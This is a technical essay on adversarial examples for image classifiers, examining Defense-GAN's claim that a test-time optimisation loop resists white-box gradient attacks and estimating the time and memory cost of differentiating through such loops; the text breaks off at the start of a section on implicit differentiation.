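# Defences that run an optimisation loop at test time: why gradient-based white-box attacks struggle against them, and what that resistance costs

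## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and defences that optimise at test time

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual setting is an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixels and outputs a label. The attacker alters a photograph by an amount nobody would notice, and the label changes.

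One family of defences puts a cleaning stage in front of the classifier. This stage is an optimisation or sampling procedure that runs afresh on every input, often for dozens of steps or more. Its designers hope that it will remove the attacker's change to the input, and that it will also obstruct gradient-based attacks, the standard way to find such changes, even when the attacker knows the whole system. The second hope is more contested, and judging it requires some knowledge of how attacks use gradients and what happens to a gradient inside a loop.

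### Small changes and how to measure them

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and for every network they studied, they could always find one that was hard to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

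Write x for the original image, x′ for the altered one and δ for the difference between them. Then x′ is an adversarial example if δ is small and the classifier gives x′ a label other than the true one. "Small" needs a ruler, and most of the literature uses one of two:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ: square every pixel's change, add the squares up, take the root.

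Suppose an image has three pixels, with values between 0 and 1, and the attacker changes them by 0.03, −0.03 and 0.01. The L∞ norm of the change is 0.03 and the L2 norm is about 0.044. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel slightly, while an L2 limit also allows a large change to a few pixels.

The limit is written ε (epsilon). A common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps. L2 figures are harder to compare between papers, because some authors give the full length and others divide it by the number of pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly.

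*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why changes this small can matter. Take a unit that multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the small shifts add together, and the sum moves by ε times n times the average size of a weight. Ten times as many pixels give ten times the shift, while the largest change to any pixel is still ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. Using an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, they changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

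### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and how much an input may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and the details of the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and can only submit inputs and see the predicted labels. One black-box method is to train a substitute network on those labels and attack it, expecting the altered images to fool the target too.

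When a defence is randomised, white-box attackers can differ in how much they know about the randomness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assumed that the attacker knows the distribution from which a defence draws its random numbers, but not the draws themselves. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), whose defence in *Defense-GAN* starts from random points, also considered a stronger attacker who has the random seed.

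Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. Accuracy under any particular attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. If an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the limit, or the search may have missed one. Most of the dispute over defence loops is about how to tell these two cases apart.

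### Attacks that follow the gradient

Training a neural network means computing how the loss, a number that is high when the answer is wrong, changes with each weight, and then adjusting the weights to lower it. A white-box attacker uses the same method, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and his co-authors. With J(x, y) for the loss on image x with true label y, and ∇ₓJ for its gradient with respect to the pixels, the attacker sets

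x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The attack moves every pixel with a non-zero derivative up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. It requires computing only one gradient. It would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear across the allowed region, but a deep network's loss is not linear there.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many smaller steps, computing a fresh gradient at each and clipping the image back to within ε of the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising under constraints, and started it from random points inside the allowed region:

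xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size and Π moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Mądry and his co-authors restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become the default test, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. However, the evidence for the conjecture came from ordinary networks with no optimisation loop in front of them.

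The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. It looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ),

where h is a term that falls to zero or below exactly when the network gives the label the attacker wants, and the constant c sets how much that counts against the size of the change. The search can be long. To choose c, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, which comes to 200,000 gradients for a single image, where FGSM needs one. Anything that makes one gradient dearer makes this kind of attack dearer by the same factor.

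### Backpropagation through two functions

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can compute the gradient. For a neural network, the attacker does this by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input.

An input x goes through a function g, and the result u = g(x) goes through a second function f, which returns a single number such as a loss. The Jacobian of g is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, with a row for each output and a column for each input. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x is the gradient of f with respect to u, written as a row, times the Jacobian of g. A row vector times a Jacobian is called a vector-Jacobian product.

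Take a case with two inputs. Let g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂) and f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂², and start at x = (2, 3). Then u = (6, 5). The gradient of f at that point is the row (1, 10), since the derivative of u₂² is 2u₂. The Jacobian of g has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1). Their product is

(1·3 + 10·1, 1·2 + 10·1) = (13, 12),

so a small increase in x₁ raises the final number 13 times as fast, and a small increase in x₂ raises it 12 times as fast.

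Backpropagation computes (13, 12) without writing out the matrix. It starts from the row (1, 10) and sends each entry back through the operation that produced the corresponding output. The multiplication x₁x₂ passes 1·3 back to x₁ and 1·2 back to x₂. The addition passes 10 back to each. The totals are 3 + 10 = 13 for x₁ and 2 + 10 = 12 for x₂.

This saves nothing with two inputs but a great deal with images. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a function that turns one such image into another has a Jacobian with 614,656 entries. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, the count is about 72 billion. The vector-Jacobian product has only as many entries as the image has pixel values. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the full gradient of a single number takes less than six times as many operations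 as computing the number itself, and typically two or three times as many, regardless of the number of inputs. It also takes more memory, because the backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass. In the worst case, the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

### Classifiers with a loop in front

These defences have the form f(g(x)), where f is an ordinary classifier and g processes the image first. If g is a smooth function, such as a single denoising network, the attacker can treat f and g as one longer network and backpropagate through both. Athalye and colleagues note that this is often enough to defeat the defence. In a defence loop, g is a sequence of L steps, each of which starts from the result of the previous one.

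These loops differ in where the input enters, and the difference matters to an attacker.

In a projection loop the input is part of the objective at every step. Defense-GAN is the model case. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short vector z of random numbers into an image resembling the training data. For an incoming image x, the defence looks for the z whose generated image lies closest to x, by taking L gradient steps on the squared distance:

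zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖².

Here η is the step size, and the starting vector z₀ is chosen at random, independently of x. The classifier then receives the generated image instead of the original. The hope is that G can closely reproduce a clean image but not the attacker's pattern. Researchers in image generation call the same procedure GAN inversion.

In other loops, the input x is only the starting point. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time, and Langevin sampling moves an image by small random steps towards images that a learned model scores as more probable. A defence built on either method runs the procedure from x, often with noise added. In the basic form, the rule for each step doesn't refer to x, so the current image holds all the information that remains about the original. A designer can also combine the two approaches by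 starting from x and adding a term that pulls each step back towards it.

Both kinds of loop are forms of purification, which changes the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) also considers defences that adapt the model itself at test time, for example by optimising corrections to its internal activations for each input.

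### Unrolling the loop

A loop of L steps is a composition of L functions, so the chain rule applies to it. An attacker can unroll the loop, treating its steps as L successive layers of one deep computation with the classifier on top. Backpropagation then runs through the classifier and back through the steps from last to first, taking a vector-Jacobian product at each. In principle, this is an ordinary gradient attack on an unusually deep network.

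Backpropagating through many layers is known to be difficult because it multiplies many Jacobians together, and the product can shrink towards zero or grow very large. How badly this affects an optimisation loop depends partly on where the input enters the loop, as an example with a single-pixel image shows.

Suppose a projection loop minimises ½(z − x)² from a fixed start with a step size of 0.1, so each step replaces z with 0.9z + 0.1x. After 100 steps, the derivative of the output with respect to x is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99997. Now suppose a second loop starts at z = x and replaces z with 0.9z at each step, converging to zero whatever x is. After 100 steps, its derivative is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Both loops have 100 layers, each of which multiplies the previous layer's output by 0.9. The derivatives differ because x feeds into every layer of the projection loop, so it can influence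 the output through the last few layers alone. In the second loop, x is only the starting point, and its influence has to pass through all 100 layers. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the second loop's derivative would be nearly 14,000.

Real loops are less regular than these examples. The generator in a projection loop is a neural network, so the factors vary across steps and directions, and the short routes do not guarantee a useful gradient. The starting-point example also exaggerates, because after 100 steps almost nothing of x is left and no classifier could label the result. A purifier whose output barely responded to its input anywhere would map every image to nearly the same output.

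## The argument as Defense-GAN stated it

Samangouei and colleagues presented Defense-GAN at the International Conference on Learning Representations. In a half-page appendix, they explained why its optimisation loop should obstruct gradient attacks. This is still the clearest early version of the argument.

### From an image to a label

The defender first trains a GAN on the classifier's training images, without labels or adversarial examples. Samangouei and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably. The defender can leave the classifier as it is or train it on the generator's reconstructions of the images. The white-box results below come from classifiers trained on reconstructions.

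For each input image x, the defence runs the projection loop from R random starting vectors, taking L gradient steps from each. It then gives the classifier the resulting image closest to x.

The main experiments used L = 200 steps and R = 10 restarts, so each image took 2,000 gradient steps. The restarts matter because the squared distance has many local minima, and a single run can get stuck in a poor one.

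In theory, the projection should hardly change a clean image, because the expected distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges. For altered images, Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesised that the projection would remove the attacker's pattern.

A defence can move images towards the training data without a loop. MagNet, an earlier defence, did this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it in a single pass. Samangouei and colleagues thought the most important difference was that Defense-GAN searched for z by gradient descent, and they expected this to help most against white-box attacks.

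### What Appendix B argues

The generator and the classifier together form an ordinary network, so the attacker can easily backpropagate from the loss to z*, the final vector the defence finds. But the attacker also needs to know how z* changes when x changes, and the optimisation loop makes that hard to compute.

Appendix B simplifies by setting R to 1. That loses little, because with ten restarts a small change to x normally leaves the same run as the winner, and the gradient depends only on that run. Write E(x, z) for the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖². The first two steps are

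z₁ = z₀ − η₀ ∇_z E(x, z₀)

z₂ = z₁ − η₁ ∇_z E(x, z₁).

(The appendix prints plus signs here. Descent needs a minus, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.) Substituting the first line into the second gives

z₂ = z₀ − η₀ ∇_z E(x, z₀) − η₁ ∇_z E(x, z₀ − η₀ ∇_z E(x, z₀)).

The input x appears once in the formula for z₁ and three times in the formula for z₂, once inside a gradient that is itself inside another gradient. It would appear seven times in the formula for z₃ and 2ᴸ − 1 times after L steps, which is a 61-digit number for L = 200.

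Nobody has to write the formula out, though. The chain rule gives the derivative after each step from the derivative after the previous one, as a toy generator shows. Let z and x be single numbers, let G(z) = z², and use a step size of 0.1. Each step then replaces z with z − 0.4z(z² − x). If Dₜ is the derivative of zₜ with respect to x, the chain rule gives

Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1.2zₜ² + 0.4x) · Dₜ + 0.4zₜ.

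If z₀ = 1 and x = 1, the match is already perfect, so z stays at 1 and the rule becomes Dₜ₊₁ = 0.2Dₜ + 0.4. The starting vector doesn't depend on x, so D₀ is 0, and the next values are 0.4, 0.48 and 0.496. They approach 0.5, which is correct because a perfect projection would return z = √x, whose derivative at x = 1 is 0.5.

In Defense-GAN, Dₜ is a Jacobian instead of a number, with 784 columns for an MNIST digit and 12,288 for a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. The multiplier, 0.2 in the toy case, also becomes a matrix, and computing it involves second derivatives of the generator. These derivatives form an array with three indices, which is probably why Samangouei and colleagues wrote of "a large number (L) of recursive chain rules and high-dimensional Jacobian tensors". They concluded that the computation becomes "increasingly prohibitive for large L".

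The unrolled computation is deep. Each step runs the generator forwards to get an image and then backwards to get the gradient for z. The MNIST generator has four layers of weights, so 200 steps, each passing through them twice, come to about 1,600 layers. But Appendix B gives no operation count, memory figure or timing for the attack. It also doesn't address whether the attacker needs the full matrices, given that backpropagation works with vector-Jacobian products.

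### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. A white-box attacker who follows gradients needs the gradient of the whole pipeline, from the classifier's output back to the original input.
2. To get that gradient, the attacker has to unroll all L steps of the loop.
3. The cost of doing so becomes prohibitive as L grows.
4. Even if the attacker pays the cost, the gradient is a poor guide to adversarial examples.
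5. A model that is this hard to attack with gradients is robust.

In Appendix B, Samangouei and colleagues stated directly that an attacker needs the gradient, that computing it requires unrolling the loop, and that this takes a prohibitive amount of computation. They only implied that the gradient would be a poor guide. In a list of Defense-GAN's distinctive features, they called it "highly non-linear" and added that the loop would make gradient attacks difficult, but they didn't say whether the difficulty would lie in computing the gradient or in using it.

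PixelDefend, a purification defence presented at the same conference, searches near the input for an image to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. According to Athalye and colleagues, PixelDefend made both points explicitly, dismissing attacks through the unrolled procedure because they would take too much computation and because the gradients would vanish.

An attacker would respond to the two grounds differently. More hardware or a better algorithm can deal with the amount of computation required, but computing the gradient faster won't help if it points in useless directions.

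The argument depends most on its last premise. Samangouei and colleagues first described Defense-GAN as resilient to white-box attacks based on gradient descent, because the attacker has to propagate the gradient back through L steps. This claim covers only one way of searching for adversarial examples. A few sentences later they wrote that a larger L "significantly increases the robustness of Defense-GAN" against such attacks, and in their conclusion they called the defence effective against white-box attacks, without limiting the claim to gradient-based ones. But a model is robust only if few adversarial examples exist within the limit, whether or not a particular search finds them.

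### The white-box results

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers, labelled A to D, on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Their FGSM attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A version of FGSM that starts with a small random change gave almost the same results. They also ran a Carlini-Wagner attack measured in the L2 norm. The attacker knew the random starting vectors, but withholding them made little difference.

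Their second set of tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs that the classifiers had to label by gender. L was again 200, but R was only 2. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "no attack" figures appear to describe the classifiers without Defense-GAN.

| Classifier | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | CelebA, no attack | CelebA, FGSM | CelebA, Carlini-Wagner |
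|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 82.1 |
| B | 96.2 | 95.6 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 91.4 | 74.7 |
| C | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 79.9 |
| D | 99.2 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 94.8 | 92.1 | 77.4 |

Defense-GAN's MNIST results looked remarkable at the time. Without a defence, FGSM cut classifier A's accuracy to 21.7% and Carlini-Wagner cut it to 14.1%. MagNet, which has no optimisation loop, left all four classifiers below 4% under Carlini-Wagner. The comparison with MagNet seems to favour the loop but doesn't isolate its effect, because the two defences also use different generative models.

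Both attacks were weak tests of this defence. FGSM suits a linear loss, and the designers call their defence highly non-linear, so FGSM is close to the least suitable attack available. Samangouei and colleagues mentioned the iterative version of FGSM but didn't use it, because they thought their three attacks covered a good range.

Defense-GAN ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with the constant c fixed at 100 and for only 100 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner had used up to 200,000. An attack as limited as Defense-GAN's can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence's optimisation loop, such as a badly chosen step size.

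The defence did worse on CelebA, and I think those results are more informative. Carlini-Wagner brought accuracy 10 to 17 points below the FGSM figures. That gap must come mostly from the attack. Poor reconstruction can't easily explain it, since the images went through the same defence with the same L and R under both attacks. The attacks do have different limits, as FGSM caps the change to each pixel, while Carlini-Wagner keeps the total change small without capping it. Still, a short Carlini-Wagner run substantially reduced accuracy on larger images despite the defence's 200 steps of gradient descent.

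### Where the attack gradients came from

All of this depends on how Samangouei and colleagues computed the gradients for their attacks, which they don't describe. They define a white-box attacker as someone who can compute gradients on both the classifier and the defence networks, which suggests that they differentiated through the loop.

The omission matters because the attack takes so much computation. Running Carlini-Wagner for 100 steps on 10,000 images takes a million gradients for each classifier. If Samangouei and colleagues unrolled 200 steps for every one of those, the computation was not prohibitive at L = 200, even on the graphics cards of the time. If they used a gradient that took less computation, they never ran the attack that Appendix B describes, and the high accuracies aren't evidence of how well that attack works. The results can support the claim that unrolling takes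 too much computation or the claim that the gradients are useless, but it's hard to see how they could support both.

Athalye and colleagues believed that the attack unrolled the loop, and they interpreted its low success rate as a sign that unrolling had spoiled the gradients. They didn't explain how they knew. They also put the misclassification rate under the Carlini-Wagner attack at 30% for the most vulnerable model, which is puzzling because the highest rate in the MNIST results is 8.4%.

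The instructions that Samangouei and colleagues published with their code don't explain how gradients pass through the reconstruction either. They name the script for the white-box experiments and list its options, including L, R and the type of attack.

A script from the later Inv-GAN project, *whitebox.py* (2019), runs such a test differently. It has many of the same options and includes a Defense-GAN setting. For FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, it computes the gradients on the bare classifier, creates the altered images, and only then runs the reconstruction on them, so the attack gradients don't account for the defence. If the classifier still labels the images correctly, this shows that the projection removes a pattern designed to fool an undefended model. That is useful to know, but it isn't a white-box result for the whole pipeline.

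This doesn't establish what Samangouei and colleagues did a year earlier. A test of this kind would explain why the attacker gained so little from knowing the starting vectors, since an attack on the bare classifier doesn't use them. But knowing them might also add little to an attack on the whole defence, because with ten restarts the defence may reach much the same image wherever it starts.

### Twenty-five steps against two hundred

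The paper's most direct evidence for the loop comes from comparing different values of L, the number of steps. Under FGSM on MNIST, classifier A kept 98.8% accuracy with 200 steps and 94.7% with 25. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that a longer loop makes the defence more robust to gradient attacks but slows inference.

A short loop also reconstructs images less accurately. After 25 steps, G(z) may still be a poor copy of x, which the classifier can get wrong even without an attack. Samangouei and colleagues measured this for another classifier, Model F, using the same ten restarts. With no attack, its accuracy was 92.7% at L = 25 and 98.6% at L = 200. Shortening the loop therefore lowered Model F's accuracy on clean images by 5.9 points, while it lowered classifier A's accuracy under attack by only 4.1 points. Worse reconstruction could account for all of classifier A's drop.

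Subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong because they come from different classifiers. At L = 25, Classifier A did better under attack than Model F did on clean images, so evidently either A is more accurate on rough reconstructions or Model F's result was low by chance (its 25-step figure is uncertain by about two points either way). To work out how much of A's drop came from the attack, we would need A's accuracy on clean images after 25 steps. The paper instead compares A's accuracy under attack with 99.7%, which appears to be its accuracy without any reconstruction.

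The number of steps, L, also affects how much of the attacker's pattern survives. In black-box tests, where the attacker never differentiates the loop, accuracy under attack first rose with L and then fell, because a long enough search begins to reproduce the pattern along with the image. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledged that L and R may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

Changing L therefore changes the depth of the computation the attacker has to differentiate, the quality of the copy, and the amount of adversarial noise in it. A cleaner experiment would use a single classifier and only the test images it labels correctly after both 25 and 200 steps. It would attack each version of the defence through its full loop, with enough iterations for the attack to converge, and then attack both again with images made without any gradient from the loop. If the longer loop helped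 only against the first attack, that would suggest it helps by making the gradient harder to use. If it helped equally against both, the better copy would be the likelier cause.

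## What it costs to differentiate through the loop

Samangouei and colleagues gave no figures for the time or memory needed to differentiate through the loop, but both can be estimated. The time is manageable at L = 200. Memory is the main obstacle for long loops, and there is a standard workaround.

### The derivative of the whole loop

With the sign corrected, each step of the loop is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η ∇_z E(x, zₜ), where E(x, z) = ‖G(z) − x‖².

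Two matrices, Jₜ and Hₜ, describe how a step responds to small changes. Jₜ is the generator's Jacobian at zₜ. Hₜ is the Hessian of E, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to z. The (i, j) entry of Hₜ is the rate at which the i-th component of the gradient changes with the j-th entry of z.

If zₜ moves by a small amount dz, the gradient moves by Hₜdz, so zₜ₊₁ moves by (I − ηHₜ)dz, where I is the identity matrix. The image x also affects the step directly. The gradient is 2Jₜᵀ(G(zₜ) − x), where ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places, so moving x by dx moves zₜ₊₁ by 2ηJₜᵀdx. Adding the two effects gives a rule for Dₜ, the derivative of zₜ with respect to x:

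Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Dₜ + 2ηJₜᵀ, with D₀ = 0.

In the earlier toy example, where G(z) = z², x = z = 1 and η = 0.1, the Hessian is 8 and the Jacobian is 2. The rule becomes Dₜ₊₁ = 0.2Dₜ + 0.4, as before.

Applying it three times gives

D₃ = 2η [J₂ᵀ + (I − ηH₂)J₁ᵀ + (I − ηH₂)(I − ηH₁)J₀ᵀ].

For L steps there are L such terms:

D_L = Σₜ (I − ηH_{L−1}) ··· (I − ηHₜ₊₁) · 2ηJₜᵀ, for t from 0 to L − 1.

Each term in the derivative of z_L with respect to x tracks the influence x has at one step. That influence enters through 2ηJₜᵀ, and every later step multiplies it by a factor I − ηH. Although x appears 2ᴸ − 1 times in the written-out formula for z_L, the derivative is a sum of only L terms, and neighbouring terms share nearly all their factors.

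The generator's second derivatives appear inside the Hessian, which is

H = 2JᵀJ + 2 Σᵢ (Gᵢ(z) − xᵢ) · ∇²Gᵢ(z).

The sum runs over pixels, and each pixel contributes its own matrix of second derivatives, ∇²Gᵢ, so an MNIST digit has 784 of these matrices at every step. An attacker doesn't need any of them, and so avoids the considerable work of computing and storing them all.

### Carrying one vector backwards

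The attacker needs only the product of D_L with one vector, the gradient of the loss with respect to z_L. The amount of computation depends on the order of multiplication. Working forwards from the first step, the attacker updates a whole matrix and has to multiply each of its 784 columns by the Hessian at every step. Working backwards from the last step, the attacker updates only one vector.

Multiplying a Hessian by a vector doesn't require computing the full Hessian either. For example, the function f(z₁, z₂) = z₁²z₂ has the gradient (2z₁z₂, z₁²). To multiply its Hessian by the vector (1, 10), we first take the dot product of the gradient and the vector, which gives the scalar s = 2z₁z₂ + 10z₁². The gradient of s is (2z₂ + 20z₁, 2z₁), which equals (26, 2) at the point (1, 3). The full Hessian at that point has the rows (6, 2) and (2, 0), and multiplying it by (1, 10) gives the same result.

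This is a Hessian-vector product. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) traces the fast method for computing it to a 1994 paper by Pearlmutter. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n, the number of variables, even though the Hessian has n² entries.

The whole attack gradient then takes four steps:

1. Run the loop forwards and keep z₀, z₁, …, z_L.
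2. Backpropagate from the loss through the classifier and the generator to z_L. Call the resulting vector a, and start a second vector g at zero.
3. For t = L − 1 down to 0, add 2ηJₜa to g, and then replace a with a − ηHₜa.
4. Return g, the gradient of the loss with respect to x.

The attacker gets both products in the third step by differentiating the number s = a · ∇_z E(x, zₜ) once, with a held fixed. Its derivative with respect to z is Hₜa, and its derivative with respect to x is −2Jₜa. Ordinary backpropagation software does this automatically when it differentiates an unrolled loop.

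In the three-step toy example, a shrinks from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04, while g grows from 0.4 to 0.48 to 0.496. The final g matches D₃ from the forward calculation.

Piecewise linear networks need care because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) encountered this problem in a Langevin defence, which they describe in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Each step of that loop moves the image along the gradient of a learned energy, a score that is low for probable images. If the energy network uses leaky ReLUs, which have one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and each step's factor in the chain rule is the identity. The correct gradient is then the same as one computed by ignoring the loop. Du and colleagues therefore trained a version of the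 energy network with a smooth activation for their main tests.

Defense-GAN largely avoids this problem. Its generator also uses ReLUs, but its objective squares the distance, so the 2JᵀJ term of the Hessian remains.

### Time

A forward step already runs the generator forwards and then backwards to get ∇_z E. Forming s from this gradient adds only a multiplication and a sum, so computing s takes about as much work as the forward step. Since s is a single number, differentiating it takes only a small multiple of that work.

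*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) puts the computation needed to differentiate through the loop at three to four times that of running it forward. Together, the two take four to five times the computation of the forward run alone, and this total doubles when the number of steps, L, doubles.

Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) found that a Hessian-vector product took not much more compute than a gradient. Their benchmarks, in the ICLR blog post *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, covered several deep networks in the software libraries JAX and PyTorch. They wrote that people often consider these products prohibitive and avoid algorithms that rely on them.

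Samangouei and colleagues needed about 0.54 seconds to reconstruct an MNIST image with Defense-GAN, using 200 steps from one starting vector. If computing a gradient, including the forward run, takes four times as long, or about 2.2 seconds, an attack with 100 gradient steps would take a little over three and a half minutes per image on the same graphics card. If it takes five times as long, the attack would take four and a half minutes.

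Ten restarts add little to this, because they can run side by side on the card and only the winner needs a backward pass.

At this rate, attacking all 10,000 MNIST test images one after another would take 25 days. But a GPU can process several images at once. In Defense-GAN's timings, twenty parallel runs took about one and a half times as long as a single run. If the backward pass benefits equally, attacking the images in batches of twenty would cut the total to about two days.

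The loop does make the most exhaustive attacks slow. Carlini and Wagner's original search, with up to 200,000 gradients, would take about five days per image here without batching. Raising L increases the computation needed for each attack and for every ordinary use of the classifier by the same factor. On the assumptions above, a 100-step attack on one image therefore takes about 400 times as much computation as defending one image, whether L is 20 or 2,000.

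### Memory

Standard software stores every layer's values from the forward run until the backward pass has used them, so memory grows in proportion to L. Mehmood and colleagues point out that carrying the derivative forwards avoids this storage. However, the attacker would then need a separate pass for each pixel value.

Checkpointing reduces memory use by repeating some of the computation. On the forward pass, the attacker saves only some of the states between steps and none of the values computed within a step. On the backward pass, the attacker restarts from a saved state, recomputes the missing values, backpropagates through them and then discards them.

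Spacing the saved states further apart means storing fewer of them but holding the inner values of more steps at once. With 1,500 steps and a saved state about every 39 steps, the attacker holds 39 states and the inner values of 39 steps, instead of the inner values of all 1,500. Each step runs forwards one extra time. The recomputed values are the same, so the gradient is unchanged apart from rounding.

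Du and colleagues saved every state, so they only needed to keep the inner values of one step at a time. In a purification loop, saving the states takes little memory compared with saving the inner values, because each state is just an image (or, in Defense-GAN, the short vector z), while the inner values include the outputs of every layer of a network.

Their loops use random noise at each step, so they also saved that noise. If the attacker recomputed a step with fresh noise, the result would belong to a different run of the defence. They checked the checkpointed gradients against ordinary ones, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million.

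In an attack on the smooth Langevin defence, using one CIFAR-10 image and a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, ordinary backpropagation used memory that rose linearly with the number of steps and no longer fitted on the card after 150. Checkpointing kept memory use constant up to the full 1,500 steps but took about twice as long for the same number of steps.

The doubling is larger than expected from the operation count. If the backward pass takes three times as long as the forward run, one more forward run should add only a quarter to the total time. Moving states on and off the GPU and launching many small computations probably account for some of the difference.

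"Constant" here refers to memory on the graphics card. Du and colleagues kept the saved states in the computer's main memory, where they accumulate slowly. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, or about 12 KB at four bytes each, so 1,500 saved states take about 18 MB, and the saved noise takes the same amount. Even if the attacker stores 20 random runs at once, the total is below 1 GB. Ordinary backpropagation had used up to 16 GB after 150 steps, or up to about 100 MB per step.

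A full attack on this defence is slow but possible. The defence's loop runs for 1,500 steps, more than seven times as many as Defense-GAN's. Du and colleagues used 100 attack steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, so each image required 2,000 forward and backward passes through the loop. This took 13 minutes per image, or about four and a half days for 510 images, on workstations with 12 GB graphics cards.

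So the third premise, that differentiating through the loop takes too much computation and memory as L grows, fails at the lengths that defenders have used. The main reasons are that the operation count is linear in L and that checkpointing reduces storage. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* had already named checkpointing for this purpose when it first appeared in 2015. Hardware improvements since 2018 matter less. A defender could still choose an L large enough to exceed any particular attacker's resources, but would have to run that many steps on every input.

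### The adjoint method

Before attackers used checkpointing on diffusion defences, some saved memory by approximating the gradient with the adjoint method, which treats the loop as the solution of a differential equation.

Suppose an image changes continuously over time according to dx/dt = f(x, t). Write a(t) for the gradient of the final loss with respect to the image at time t. It obeys an equation of its own,

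da/dt = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ a,

which the attacker can solve backwards from the end, where a is known. The factor ∂f/∂x depends on x(t), so the attacker solves the first equation backwards at the same time and rebuilds the images instead of storing them. Memory then doesn't grow with the number of steps. Diffusion purification needs a version for equations with noise, in which the backward solution reuses the noise from the forward run.

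The error arises because a computer solves both equations in finite steps, and stepping backwards doesn't exactly undo stepping forwards. For dx/dt = −x, starting at x = 1, with ten steps of size 0.1, each forward step multiplies x by 0.9, so x ends at about 0.349. Each backward step multiplies it by 1.1, so x returns to 0.904 instead of 1. With a hundred steps of size 0.01, it returns to 0.990. This equation is linear, so ∂f/∂x is the same everywhere and the wrong states don't affect the gradient. In a neural network, ∂f/∂x varies from image to image, and the attacker evaluates it at images the defence never produced.

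The original evaluation of DiffPure, a diffusion purification defence from 2022, used the adjoint method. Du and colleagues found that this method left many more images correctly classified than their own attack did. It was also slower, taking 23 minutes per image against 18 for checkpointing on the same hardware, although they expected larger batches to help it slightly. They were promoting a competing attack, so an independent comparison would be useful. The adjoint equation carries an approximate gradient back along the whole path, so their claim that the method doesn't let an attack backpropagate through the whole sampling chain is too strong.

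A related problem affects neural ODEs, which are networks defined by a differential equation. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu) cites earlier work on adversarially trained neural ODEs in which a loose error tolerance in the solver could hide the useful gradient from an attacker.

### Implicit differentiation

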